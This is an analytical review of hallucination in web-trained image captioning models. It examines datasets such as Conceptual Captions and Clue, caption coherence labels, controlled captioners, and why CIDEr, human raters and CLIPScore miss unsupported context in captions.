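| Transformer | COCO | 47.8% | 36.2% | 27.5% | 35.9 |
| Recurrent network | Conceptual Captions | 57.1% | 41.8% | 27.7% | 27.5 |
| Transformer | Conceptual Captions | 65.9% | 50.6% | 35.5% | 22.7 |

At least two of three raters approved 50.6% of the captions from the web-trained Transformer and 36.2% of those from the COCO-trained one. The gap for the recurrent networks was almost the same. Singh, Goswami and Parikh (2020) point out in *Are we pretraining it right?* that Flickr30K's photographs come from the same website as COCO's. If anything, the test should have favoured the COCO-trained models, which makes the result more convincing. Still, nearly half of the best model's captions did not get majority approval.

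CIDEr ranked the models in the opposite order. Sharma and colleagues attributed this partly to hallucination, which lowers a caption's CIDEr score only a little but its human ratings a great deal. Rohrbach and colleagues' results support the claim about CIDEr. But style could also explain the reversal. Crowd workers wrote the reference captions for both Flickr30K and COCO, so a model trained on COCO produces captions in the style of the references. A correct caption such as "the cloister of the cathedral" may share hardly any words with five reference captions describing a stone corridor.

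On the other test sets, CIDEr scores depended strongly on whether the model was trained on the same dataset. On COCO's test images, the COCO-trained Transformer scored 103.2 and the web-trained one 34.5. On the Conceptual Captions test set, the COCO-trained model scored 19.0 and the web-trained one 167.6. The 167.6 may be too high, because a later version of the dataset dropped test examples that were too close to training examples, according to Google's *User FAQ*. The Flickr30K ratings do not have this problem.

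People preferred the web-trained captions, but this does not establish that those captions mentioned fewer objects that were absent from the image. A rater could label a caption BAD because it named something absent, got the activity wrong, was too vague or was badly written. Sharma and colleagues did not ask raters for their reasons and reported no hallucination rate. CHAIR did not exist yet, though they could have had raters count absent objects by hand. Other researchers later used CHAIR to test models trained on web data.

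A GOOD label also does not mean that the image supports the whole caption. In *Quality Estimation for Image Captions Based on Large-scale Human Evaluations*, Levinboim, Thapliyal and colleagues (2019) showed volunteers captions from models trained on Conceptual Captions and asked a similar question: "Is this a good caption for the image?" They acknowledged that raters' answers to a single yes-or-no question don't show how a caption is wrong. For one photograph, 75% of the ratings for "this is a picture of a yacht" were positive, compared with about 88% for "the yacht is a great place to take a rest". The higher-rated caption expresses an opinion that the photograph does not support, so web-trained models could earn better ratings while making more claims of this kind.

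### Other differences between the two datasets

Even if the web-trained models did invent fewer objects, the experiment could not show that weaker correlations were the reason. The two training sets differed in several ways at once:

- **Size:** the COCO models trained on about 118,000 images with at least five captions each, and the web models on 3.3 million images with one caption each. That is 28 times as many images and over five times as many captions.
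- **Kinds of image:** Conceptual Captions includes product pictures, drawings and cartoons as well as photographs.
- **Wording:** the web models could choose from about 25,000 words and the COCO models from about 9,000. A COCO-trained model may not have had the word "cloister" at all.
- **Number of objects:** web images tend to show fewer things. Singh and colleagues ran an object detector on both datasets and found an average of 32 objects per image in Conceptual Captions and 44 in COCO.

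The number of objects affects the argument about correlations, because a picture with fewer objects has fewer pairs of them. Thirty-two objects make 496 pairs and 44 make 946. The detector's counts are rough, but the difference is large. If web-trained models do form weaker associations between objects, the cause might be simpler pictures rather than more varied ones.

A fairer comparison would at least have held the number of images constant. Singh and colleagues did something close to this two years later. They cut Conceptual Captions to the same number of image-caption pairs as COCO, pretrained one model on each, then trained both to answer questions about COCO photographs. The model pretrained on COCO answered 69.9% correctly, and the one pretrained on web data 68.6%. This is weak evidence about hallucination, and COCO had an obvious advantage on its own photographs. But it suggests that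 web captions are no better than crowd-written ones, pair for pair, and that much of their value may lie in their quantity.

Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, tested the correlation hypothesis more directly, using only COCO. They gave captioners a list of the objects in each image as an extra input. In about half of the training examples, they replaced an object in both the list and the caption with another one, so "a person is playing with a dog" might become "a fork is playing with a dog". The swaps made rare object pairings more common in the training data. The table gives the share of captions that mention an absent object (CHAIR$_s$) for two captioners, TopDown-BB and the newer AoA.

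| Training | TopDown-BB | AoA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| With a list of objects | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| With a list of objects and swaps | 5.9–6.3% | 6.2–6.5% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model labels for the objects in each photograph. Weakening the correlations between objects helped in every case, but by less than one percentage point, so these correlations seem to be a cause of hallucination, though perhaps a small one. However, the swaps changed only words and labels, not the photographs, so they could not remove anything the models had learned from the images.

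Biten and colleagues also argued that more data "from the same biased world" could not eliminate hallucination, because the same patterns would recur or grow stronger. This may be too pessimistic about web data. If COCO's selection of photographs exaggerates how often children sit near cakes, a broader collection would reduce the exaggeration. But varied data will not remove a pattern that exists in the world, and children at tables do often have cake. Web text also has patterns of its own, such as the link between singers on stage and awards shows. Sharma and colleagues did not measure how strongly objects were correlated in either dataset, so they could not show that the web's correlations were weaker.

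### What the 90.3% quality figure covers

Sharma and colleagues also had people rate the dataset itself. Three raters judged each of about 4,000 captions from the test set, using the same GOOD and BAD labels. Of these captions, 96.9% were rated GOOD by at least one rater, 90.3% by at least two, and 78.5% by all three. They described this as "an accuracy of ~90%" when they announced the dataset on Google's research blog.

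The figure is good evidence that the filters worked. Web pages contain a lot of alt-text unrelated to the picture, and little of it seems to have survived. But "accuracy" is a misleading word for what the raters measured. They could not check whether the people in a photograph were actors, and the question did not require them to judge whether the image showed that they were. By common sense, "actors attend the premiere at festival" is a good caption for a photograph of glamorous-looking people.

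The ratings also cover only a sample of the captions. The researchers removed captions without majority approval from the test set, but left the training set as the program had produced it. If the training captions are of the same quality, about 320,000 of them would not get two GOOD labels.

Later researchers have treated these ratings as a measure of how many captions do not match their images. *BiCro* (2023) cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that 3% to 20% of the pairs are "mismatched or weakly-matched", and *PCSR* (2025) repeats the range as the dataset's noise rate. Sharma and colleagues gave no such estimate. The numbers appear to come from subtracting their approval rates from 100%, since all three raters rejected 3.1% of the captions and at least one rejected 21.5%. Using the ratings this way counts every caption that all three raters approved as a correct match, including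 any that call a stranger an actor.

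## Unsupported context and opinion in web-trained captioners, 2019–2020

The people who rated Conceptual Captions in 2018 judged whether each caption was good, but did not have to decide whether the picture supported all of it. Two of the dataset's creators, Piyush Sharma and Radu Soricut, returned to that question with Malihe Alikhani and others at Rutgers University. In *Clue*, Alikhani and colleagues argued that web-trained captioners avoided naming absent objects but introduced "different, more subtle and harder-to-detect issues". For example, a reader has to ask "is this actually the new general manager?" when a model gives a man that title, and "whose judgment is this anyway?" when it calls his suit stylish.

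*Clue* was the first paper to clearly describe the problems of unsupported context and opinion in web-trained captioners. The claim about absent objects rests on the 2018 paper, whose direct evidence was captions for four pictures, and *Clue* does not test it further. The study adds a way to label how a caption relates to its picture, and it counts those labels in web text and in model output.

### Relations between a picture and its text

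The labels come from coherence theory, which linguists developed to explain how readers connect one sentence with the next. In "Max spilt a bucket of water. He tripped on his shoelace", the second sentence gives the reason for the first. If the second sentence were "He spilt it all over the rug", it would add detail instead. No word in either version marks the connection, so readers have to infer it.

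Alikhani, Khalid and Stone (2023), in *Image–text coherence and its implications for multimodal AI*, use these sentences to introduce the theory and then show that interpreting pictures takes the same kind of inference. For example, the text "looking out the window" describes the cat when it accompanies a photograph of a cat behind glass, but describes the camera's position when the photograph was taken through a museum window with nobody in view.

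*Clue* has five such relations, plus a label for text that does not fit the picture. Four of the examples below are captions that the study's captioner produced for one photograph of a horse.

| Label | What the text does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | describes what the picture recognisably shows | "horse and rider jumping a fence" |
| Subjective | gives a reaction or an evaluation | "the most beautiful horse in the world" |
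| Action | describes a longer process of which the picture is one moment | "young happy boy swimming in the lake" |
| Story | gives a free-standing account of the circumstances, including background and instructions | "horse competes in the event" |
| Meta | says when, where or how somebody took the picture | "horse and rider jumping a fence during a race" |
| Irrelevant | does not match the picture | "a field of strawberries", beside a man walking |

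A caption can have several labels. The one about the swimming boy is also Visible and, presumably because of "happy", Subjective.

Some boundaries are not obvious from the definitions. "In the snow" counts as Visible, but "in the city" counts as Meta because it gives a location. "Close-up" and "portrait" are also Meta because they describe how the photographer framed the picture. "I want" and "I need" are Story rather than Subjective because they report a definite state of the speaker. "She is an actress and model" is Story because it gives background that the picture does not contain.

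These labels don't mean that a caption is wrong. Subjective comes closest, since an opinion from a captioning model is by definition a subjective hallucination. Story and Meta captions could contain context hallucinations, but they could also contain supported statements. For example, "Close-up of a flower" is a Meta caption that anyone can check by looking at the image.

Some captions that fitted none of *Clue*'s labels identified a person by name or a product by brand. Alikhani and colleagues called this relation Identification but did not annotate it, because Conceptual Captions had replaced most names with general classes. *Clue* therefore can't be used to measure how often a captioner gives somebody the wrong name.

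### The captions and the annotators

The study compared two sets of captions. The first was a random sample of 5,000 image-text pairs from the training part of Conceptual Captions. The second was 5,000 captions by models entered in a 2019 challenge based on that dataset. Alikhani and colleagues took these from five of the top models, which had all captioned the same 1,000 pictures from Open Images, a separate Google collection. Google, which ran the challenge, asked entrants to submit captions for an open set of test pictures, had people rate the leading models' captions, and planned to publish the captions and ratings.

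They first tried crowd workers, but the results of the pilot studies were unsatisfactory. Two undergraduate linguistics students did the labelling instead, for $20 an hour. To check consistency, both students labelled the same 300 pairs, and their agreement on Cohen's kappa was 0.81. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.81 means that the annotators agreed about 90% of the time, which is high for judgments of this kind. But all 300 pairs came from the web text, and the annotators may have agreed less about model output, which contains more captions that are hard to interpret. The kappa also combines all the labels, and some may have been much harder than others.

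The final number of labelled captions may be lower than 10,000, since *Cross-Modal Coherence for Text-to-Image Retrieval* (Alikhani, Han and colleagues, 2021) puts it at 7,559. The combined percentages in the original paper also match a mix of about 59% web text and 41% model output, rather than equal halves. These figures imply roughly 4,500 web captions and 3,100 model captions, which is still enough that chance cannot explain the larger differences between the two sets.

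### More Meta captions and fewer opinions

| Label | Web text | Model output | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 65.0% | 69.7% | +4.7 |
| Subjective | 9.8% | 2.0% | −7.8 |
| Action | 18.8% | 11.2% | −7.6 |
| Story | 29.8% | 17.2% | −12.7 |
| Meta | 24.6% | 58.9% | +34.4 |
| Irrelevant | 3.1% | 17.0% | +13.9 |

The largest change is in Meta, which rises 34 points in the paper's table, from 24.59% for web text to 58.94% for model output. The table is more reliable than the paper's prose, which puts the increase at "around 25%", because that figure matches neither the difference in points nor the relative increase.

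Alikhani and colleagues took the rise as a sign of context hallucination. They were also concerned that the Visible and Meta labels overlapped 22.5% of the time in web text and 54.6% in model output. A caption with both labels combines a description of the picture with information about the circumstances in which it was taken, as in "horse and rider jumping a fence during a race". A reader who can see that the description is right may trust the other information too.

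The models produced many more Meta captions, and the overlap grew with them. If the figures are shares of all captions, about nine in ten Meta captions were also Visible in both sets, so the increase in overlap is less informative than it looks.

Only 2% of the models' captions were Subjective, compared with 10% of the web captions in their training data. This weakens the claim that web training leads to subjective hallucination. The models' captions may contain fewer opinions because the models are designed to generate probable captions. Web authors praise things in many different ways, so any particular phrase of praise may be less probable than a stock description.

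The rise in Irrelevant captions bears on whether web-trained models still described things that were not there. If they had largely stopped, one would not expect 17% of their captions to fail to match the picture. However, a caption can fail to match without naming an absent object, and the annotators also marked near misses, such as "horses in a field" for a picture of donkeys, as minor errors. *Clue* does not show that web training solved the older problem of describing absent objects, because it reports no rate for them and includes no COCO-trained captioner for comparison.

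### Examples from the winning models

The challenge winners' slides contain examples of unsupported context. In *The winning challenge entry*, Luo, Vered and colleagues compare five versions of their captioner on the same pictures. In the captions for a football photograph, a player "makes a save" in one, scores the first or opening goal in two, scores "his team's first goal" in a fourth, and scores the second goal in the fifth. At least some of these must be wrong, and a photograph of a player cannot show how many goals came before. For a landscape that one version captioned "a view of the mountains", two others produced "the hills are alive with the sound of music".

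These captions resemble the training text. Luo and colleagues report that the most common caption in the training set was "actor arrives at the premiere", which occurred 7,227 times. "Actor attends the world premiere" occurred another 2,229 times. The third most common caption, "digital art selected for the #", is website boilerplate and occurred 4,707 times. Alikhani and colleagues give almost the same words as an example of an Irrelevant caption.

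Luo and colleagues knew that many training captions, such as "football team will play for the first time next season", had little to do with what was visible. After the first few passes through the data, they ignored the 20% of captions in each training batch to which the model assigned the lowest probability. This consistently improved their automatic scores.

However, this method removes unusual captions, which are not necessarily the unsupported ones. A garbled line about a sponsored video and a programming language had one of the lowest probabilities and was well worth removing. The caption "actor during an interview with comedian", which mentions two professions and an occasion, had one of the highest. An unsupported claim that appears thousands of times is easy to predict, so the method will tend to keep it.

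### How much of the Meta increase could be hallucination

Alikhani and colleagues counted how many statements were of each kind, but did not check whether the statements were true or the pictures supported them. The rates can therefore only suggest how common context hallucination might be.

It is unclear which labels should count as signs of context hallucination. The paper connects context hallucination with Meta when discussing the web and model captions, but says it is likely to be found under Story and Subjective when discussing its own captioner. Meta became more common while Story and Subjective became less common, so whether the risk appears to have risen or fallen depends on which labels are counted.

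The annotators also divided Meta captions into those about when, where and how somebody took the picture. The paper gives these as shares of the Meta captions. Multiplying by the overall Meta rates gives their shares of all captions:

| Information in the caption | Web text | Model output |
|---|---|---|
| How (such as "close-up" or "view") | 15.8% | 42.9% |
| Where | 7.0% | 24.2% |
| When | 8.3% | 12.8% |

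Statements about how the photographer took the picture increased the most, but a viewer can usually check those. For example, "a view of the lake" is not a context hallucination. Statements about place more than tripled, which is more worrying, although the image will also support some of them, as when a photograph full of tall buildings is captioned "in the city".

The "when" share of Meta captions fell from 33.7% to 21.8%, but there were so many more Meta captions that the share of all captions mentioning a time rose. Alikhani and colleagues concluded from the fall in the "when" share that the models had become worse at giving times.

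A fairer estimate of the risk would leave out "how" and count captions that give a time or place or have the Story label. The published totals do not show how many captions do more than one of these, so the share can only be given as a range. It is between 30% and 45% for web text and between 24% and 54% for model output. These ranges overlap too much to tell from the study whether the models made such statements more or less often than web authors did.

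Even the upper figure for the models, 54%, is only a rough ceiling on context hallucination. Many of the statements it includes will be supported, but it can also leave out unsupported ones. For example, the caption "actor wearing a black suit" could be labelled Visible because it mainly describes the picture, although the man's profession is a guess.

The comparison also leaves out the fact that web authors usually know whether there was a race. Even if the model made this kind of statement at the same rate as they did, its statements would have been less reliable.

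### Different pictures and an uncertain baseline

The two sets of captions also describe different pictures. The web captions came with images from news sites, shops and blogs, while the model captions describe photographs from Open Images. If Open Images contains more landscapes, for example, more of its captions would begin with "a view of", whether people or models wrote them. Labelling human captions for the same 1,000 photographs, or model captions for the 5,000 web images, would have separated the effect of the models from that of the pictures.

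Within the web set alone, captions differed greatly by source. Alikhani and colleagues compared the four sites that supplied the most pairs. Captions from Getty Images, a photograph agency, were mostly Visible and Meta, while those from the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, were mostly Story and rarely Action. An agency needs captions that help buyers find pictures, whereas a newspaper uses pictures to illustrate events. The captioner receives the picture without its source, so it learns a mixture of these caption styles and has no basis for choosing the appropriate one.

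The 24.6% figure for Meta captions in web text is also in some doubt. In *CORDIAL*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Anantha Ramakrishnan and Lee (2025) used 1,183 test pairs from the public version of *Clue*, which they describe as web text. Their accuracy figures imply that 501 of the pairs, or 42%, were Meta. If that is the true rate for web text, the share of Meta captions rose much less in model output than the original table suggests. More likely, the public version also contains model captions, because *Clue*'s combined figures give almost exactly 42% once the irrelevant pairs are removed.

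### Predicting the relation

Alikhani and colleagues wanted a captioner that could produce a chosen kind of caption. This required labels on all 3.3 million training captions, far more than two students could annotate, so they trained a classifier on the pairs the students had labelled.

They first reduced each pair to a single label. Any caption with a Meta label became Meta, so "Forest on a sunny day", which the annotators had labelled both Visible and Meta, would become Meta. Of the rest, any caption with a Visible label and no Subjective label became Visible. For all others, they picked one of the annotators' labels at random.

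The best classifier combined one network's numerical summary of the caption with another's summary of the image. The researchers trained it on 3,400 caption-image pairs and tested it on 510. They measured its performance with F1, which balances the share of assigned labels that are correct against the share of correct labels that the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Label | Share of pairs | F1 |
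|---|---|---|
| Visible | 46.7% | 0.69 |
| Meta | 23.4% | 0.48 |
| Story | 19.1% | 0.57 |
| Subjective | 7.1% | 0.45 |
| Irrelevant | 2.5% | 0.00 |
| Action | 1.3% | 0.00 |
| Average, weighted by share | | 0.57 |

An average of 0.57 is modest, and the classifier failed completely on Irrelevant and Action, which had few examples. The failure on Irrelevant matters most because that label depends on comparing the caption with the picture.

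The other labels seem to depend mainly on wording. In an earlier version of the task, which allowed several labels per caption, a text-only classifier had an average F1 of 0.65, and adding the image raised it only to 0.67. Alikhani and Stone (2019), in *"Caption" as a Coherence Relation*, had already found that captions written to describe pictures use a distinctively limited range of verbs. A classifier can learn such patterns and recognise that "the new general manager of the team" is background information, but it cannot use them to tell whether the picture shows a manager or even a man.

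General-purpose models also had difficulty predicting the labels. In early 2025, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave several of them the label definitions and some examples. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an unweighted average F1 of 0.35 across five labels, compared with 0.43 for a small classifier trained on *Clue*. Claude was better than the classifier at recognising opinions (0.43 against 0.27) but much worse at Meta (0.34 against 0.69).

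Part of this gap probably comes from the dataset's convention that Meta overrides every other label. When the task allowed several labels, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.59. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### A captioner that takes the relation as input

The captioner was a Transformer that received three things: a numerical summary of the image, a list of objects that Google's image-recognition service had detected in it, and the desired relation $r$. The relation also replaced the usual start marker, so the decoder had it before writing the first word. In the notation used earlier, the model learned

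$$\log p(S \mid I, r) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(S_t \mid I, r, S_1, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

During training, $r$ was the label the classifier had predicted for the caption. When the model captions a new picture, the user chooses $r$. For comparison, the researchers trained a plain version with the same design, in which $r$ was always a symbol meaning "none".

The model now learns separate word frequencies for each relation. In the earlier example, 30 of every 100 captions for men in suits mentioned a manager, so the plain model has a probability of about 30% of mentioning one. Suppose the classifier labels 50 of those 100 captions Visible, including only 5 of the 30 that mention a manager. When the user asks for a Visible caption, the probability of mentioning a manager falls to 5 in 50, or 10%. A more accurate classifier would lower this probability further.

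The two students then labelled the models' captions for pictures from Conceptual Captions. Each row below is for one request, and each column gives the share of captions with a given label.

| Relation requested | Visible | Subjective | Action | Story | Meta | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain model) | 52.1% | 11.4% | 10.7% | 51.3% | 31.2% | 12.2% |
| Visible | 79.9% | 2.6% | 10.8% | 16.0% | 32.8% | 12.3% |
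| Subjective | 31.7% | 24.4% | 6.3% | 45.0% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Story | 25.0% | 2.6% | 8.8% | 58.8% | 17.7% | 9.9% |
| Meta | 42.8% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 17.3% | 46.5% | 21.4% |

Asking for Visible captions raised their share from 52.1% to 79.9%, while the share of Story captions fell from 51.3% to 16.0% and Subjective captions from 11.4% to 2.6%. The study's most useful result is that the same design, trained on the same web text, made far fewer statements of the kinds most likely to be unsupported once the user could ask for a description. For one picture, the plain model wrote "the best pizza in the world". The controlled model, asked for a Visible caption, wrote "the pizza at restaurant is seen", which is clumsy but leaves out the opinion.

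It also adds a restaurant, and judging by the figures, this may not be unusual. Asking for Visible captions left the Meta share almost unchanged. Statements about time fell from 9.5% to 5.6%, but those about place rose from 5.3% to 8.6%. The share of Irrelevant captions did not fall either, so the request changed the kind of caption the model wrote without making it more likely to match the picture. Alikhani, Khalid and Stone later wrote that the controlled captioner produced substantially fewer irrelevant captions, but the original table does not support this, and the Irrelevant share nearly doubled when the user asked for Meta captions.

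Other requests succeeded less often. Fewer than half of the captions requested as Meta were Meta, and only 24.4% of those requested as Subjective were Subjective. Alikhani, Khalid and Stone give 45% as the success rate for Subjective, but in the original table that is the share of Subjective requests that produced Story captions. The classifier was weakest on Subjective among the four relations that users could request, so the captioner probably learned from many mislabelled examples.

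The plain model's figures are useful for comparison with the other rows, but they are not estimates of how such a model behaves on web pictures in general, because the researchers chose the test pictures according to the relation their classifier predicted for the plain model's captions. This selection may explain why Story captions were so much more common here than in the output of the challenge models.

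### Better ratings with the same relevance

Alikhani and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate captions for pictures whose original web text was labelled Visible. Workers rated 86% of the controlled model's captions good, compared with 74% of the plain model's. When they had to choose between the two, they preferred the controlled model's caption 68.2% of the time. Models in the 2019 challenge had averaged 67% good, but on different pictures.

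The choice of pictures probably helped, because images that web authors have already described in visual terms are likely to suit a plain description. The results may not carry over to other images, such as a newspaper photograph whose original text explained a court case.

Workers also scored the captions from 0 to 5 for quality and for relevance to the picture. The controlled captions scored higher on quality (3.44, up from 2.83), but the change in relevance, from 4.40 to 4.43, was not statistically significant. This fits the unchanged share of Irrelevant captions. Workers apparently preferred the controlled captions for reasons other than a closer match to the pictures.

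The improvement did not raise the CIDEr score. The controlled model scored 0.958 and the plain model 0.964, because the web references contain the mixture of relations that the controlled model was designed to avoid. In *COSMic*, İnan, Soricut and colleagues (2021) later used the controlled model's output to train a metric that takes the relation into account.

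## Why scores and human raters miss these errors

Developers can check a model's captions by comparing them with reference captions, asking people to rate them, or, since 2021, scoring them with a network that compares text with pictures directly. All three methods are better at catching objects that aren't in the picture than context the picture doesn't support, such as a caption that wrongly calls a man the new manager. These context errors start in training, which rewards the model for this kind of guess.

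### How training rewards a guess

Suppose a training set contains many photographs of men in suits that the captioner cannot tell apart, and that the text beside a quarter of them includes "the new manager". If the model gives that phrase a probability of $p$, its average loss on the choice between the phrase and anything else is

$$L(p) = -0.25 \ln p - 0.75 \ln (1-p)$$

A model that gives the phrase a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 1.16 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Nearly all of this comes from the quarter of photographs whose captions include the phrase. A model that gives it 0.25 has a loss of 0.56, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.25, although nothing in the pictures shows who is a manager.

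Beam search looks for the most probable caption, so the captioner will mention a new manager for nearly all of these photographs or nearly none. If it chose captions at random according to their probabilities, it would mention one for a quarter of them. If "a man in a suit" has a probability of 40%, the captioner will write that every time. But if the other 75% is divided among fifteen different descriptions with 5% each, it will mention the manager every time. Real beam search compares unfinished sentences, so the outcome is less clear-cut, but it favours claims that many authors word in the same way. Hypernymization created more of these claims by replacing thousands of names with "actor".

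Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove something more general about language models. They consider a model trained only on true statements, and show that its error rate is bounded by how well it could tell true statements from false ones:

$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The misclassification rate comes from treating the model as a classifier that accepts any statement whose probability is above a threshold, and testing it on an equal mixture of true statements and errors. The other terms are the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, and a measure of miscalibration that is usually small after this kind of training. The main example is birthdays. If the training text doesn't mention a person's birthday, no pattern in the text reveals it, so the classifier can only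 guess, and a model that fits the text well will produce wrong dates.

A stranger's job is like a stranger's birthday in that the photograph does not contain the answer. But the bound is weaker for jobs, because they can be easier to guess than a date with 364 wrong alternatives. A captioner that writes "actor" for somebody on a red carpet has a good chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues also count only false statements as errors, whereas a correct guess about a stranger's job is still a context hallucination.

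"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that later training doesn't stop models from guessing because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know" when unsure. In captioning, the closest thing to "I don't know" is a plain description such as "a man in a suit".

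Measuring a model's uncertainty might catch its guesses. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, did this for four captioners trained on COCO. Of the verbs generated with the most uncertainty, 22% to 44% did not suit the picture, compared with 0% to 3% of those generated with the least. The best warning sign was disagreement between several trained copies of the same model. This may not work for the manager, because copies that have all learned the same 25% will agree. Xiao and Wang tested only objects and verbs, so their results don't settle whether it would.

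### References that make the same claims

Comparing captions with web text does not correct for this, because the same kind of author wrote the references. Suppose the reference for a photograph is "the new manager of the team". The guess "the new manager of the club" matches five of its six words, while the caption "a man in a suit" matches none. The guess also shares four of the reference's five two-word sequences, three of its four three-word sequences and two of its three four-word sequences, so it earns CIDEr credit at every length. The overlap would be the same if the reference were "the new manager of the bank".

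Guessing can raise a captioner's score even when the guess is usually wrong. If a quarter of the references for look-alike photographs have this form, a captioner that always guesses the manager will match about 21% of the reference words on average, ignoring chance matches with the other references. To score as well, the caption "a man in a suit" would have to match more than a fifth of the references completely.

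Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, give the clearest evidence that web references penalise plain description. They took a captioner trained on Conceptual Captions and trained it further on a game. The captioner described a picture, and a second network had to pick that picture out of 100 using only the caption. This made the captions plainer and more descriptive. CIDEr scores for the same captioner then moved in opposite directions depending on who had written the references:

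| References | CIDEr before | CIDEr after |
|---|---|---|
| Web text (Conceptual Captions) | 87.2 | 55.3 |
| Crowd-written captions (COCO) | 37.0 | 53.2 |

For one picture, the original captioner produced "digital art selected for the #", which matched the web reference exactly. After the extra training, it produced "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". The second caption is far more informative about the picture, but a word-overlap metric gives the first a perfect score. When people played the same game, the new captions helped them more than the web text did.

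Crowd-written references avoid much of this problem, but scores such as CIDEr work well only when the captions resemble COCO's in length and style, according to *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025). A low score may therefore mean that a caption is unsupported by the image, or just that it is longer than the references.

### What a rater can check

Human raters look at the picture, so they can catch most absent objects. A rater can reject "a child with a cake" by looking for the cake, but would need the club's records to reject "the new manager of the team". The photograph looks the same whether that claim is true or false, so the rater can only judge whether the claim is plausible. A captioner has learned which claims tend to accompany such pictures, so its guesses are usually plausible, and raters are least likely to question the ones that are most likely to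 persist through training.

In *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) tested how well people detect false context. They paired news captions with convincing photographs from other stories, such as a picture of the right politician at the wrong event. For each of 200 pairs, half of them genuine, five crowd workers answered the question "Could this image belong to the given caption?" The researchers told them not to use search engines.

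Workers accepted 96% of the genuine pairs but rejected only 35% of the false ones. They did worst when the photograph showed the right person in the wrong context. Their accuracy was 66% overall and 59% on pairs for which they said a search would have helped. For comparison, *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of roughly 92% human agreement on a test that swaps one object in a COCO caption for a similar one, such as a bicycle for a motorcycle.

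The two tests are too different for an exact comparison. The news pairs were deliberately difficult, and the researchers had removed many that an automatic model could easily reject. Workers also had to judge whether the image *could* belong to the caption, so accepting a plausible false pair was not really a mistake. But caption raters are normally in the same position, because they can only tell whether a caption could be true, and a caption with a context hallucination usually could be.

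### Ten answers to one question

The Caption-Quality dataset, by Levinboim and colleagues, contains about 600,000 ratings of captions that web-trained models generated for photographs from Open Images. Ten volunteers saw each photograph with its caption and answered yes or no to "Is this a good caption for the image?" or skipped the question. The researchers dropped captions with more than two skips, averaged the remaining answers, and rounded the result to the nearest eighth.

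The ratings are fairly stable. When two groups of ten volunteers rated the same 509 captions four weeks apart, 85% of the paired scores differed by no more than 0.25. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals, but it can't add information that none of them had. If all ten volunteers find a job title plausible, the caption will get a high, stable score even if the title is wrong.

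Some of the published examples show what the question can and cannot detect:

| Picture | Caption | Score |
|---|---|---|
| people on a beach | "people walking along the beach" | 0.5 from one group, 0.25 from another |
| | "person and her husband take a walk" | 0.125 |
| performers | "the cast of musical film" | 0.75 |
| | "the cast performs on stage." | 0.5 |
| | "the team at the opening." | 0.375 |

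Volunteers gave the caption about a husband a very low score, so they sometimes reject unsupported context. But they gave the highest score in the second group to a caption that includes a guess about which production the performers were in. Levinboim and colleagues observe that higher-scoring captions tend to contain more information or fewer mistakes. A guess adds information, so it will tend to raise the score if nobody can tell that it is wrong.

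These examples are limited evidence. Two groups of volunteers gave the same beach caption different scores, 0.25 and 0.5. The caption that called a yacht a great place to rest and the plain caption differed by only 0.125, half the difference between those groups. This suggests that volunteers did not penalize the opinion, but not that they preferred it.

The choice of pictures also limits what the dataset can show about context. For legal and privacy reasons, the researchers removed photographs in which a program detected faces. This would have excluded most pictures of people on red carpets or at press conferences, where a captioner is most likely to guess a job or an occasion, so raters had fewer chances to wrongly accept such a guess.

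A follow-up study improved the questions by having three professional raters per caption judge separately whether it was correct and whether it would help someone who could not see the picture. This distinguishes a helpful description from "a view of the game from my living room", which may be correct but is of little use. However, it gives raters no more evidence about correctness. The researchers' example of a more descriptive caption is "Ice hockey player celebrates his goal against sports team". A photograph can show a player celebrating, but usually not that he was the one who scored.

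### Scoring captions with CLIP

CLIP is a pair of networks that researchers at OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their accompanying web text. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a text, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and text came from the same place. Hessel and colleagues used this to score captions without any references. For an image list $v$ and a caption list $c$, their score is

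$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v), 0)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In practice it rarely exceeds 0.4, so multiplying it by 2.5 spreads the scores over most of the range from 0 to 1.

If web pages often put "the new manager" beside photographs of men in suits, a network trained to match text with images may learn to give the phrase and the photographs similar lists of numbers. The training doesn't distinguish words that describe a picture from words that merely tend to accompany it. Researchers have compared CLIP's scores for several kinds of caption pair, and the results are more mixed than this argument suggests.

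| Captions compared | Result |
|---|---|
| correct caption, or the same with one object swapped | correct one scored higher in 87.2% of pairs |
| literal caption, or a comment written in a given personality | literal one scored higher in 80% |
| two machine captions for a news photograph | same choice as people in 65% |
| description of an image, or a caption adding context | description scored higher in 49.4% |

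Hessel and colleagues found that CLIPScore was good at spotting swapped objects. It beat CIDEr's score with one reference caption (82.5%), but not its score with four (90.6%). They also found that CLIPScore favoured literal captions over comments written in a "dramatic" or "sympathetic" voice, so it does not seem to reward opinion in general. But those comments were meant to be engaging on social media, and may have resembled web alt-text less than the literal captions did.

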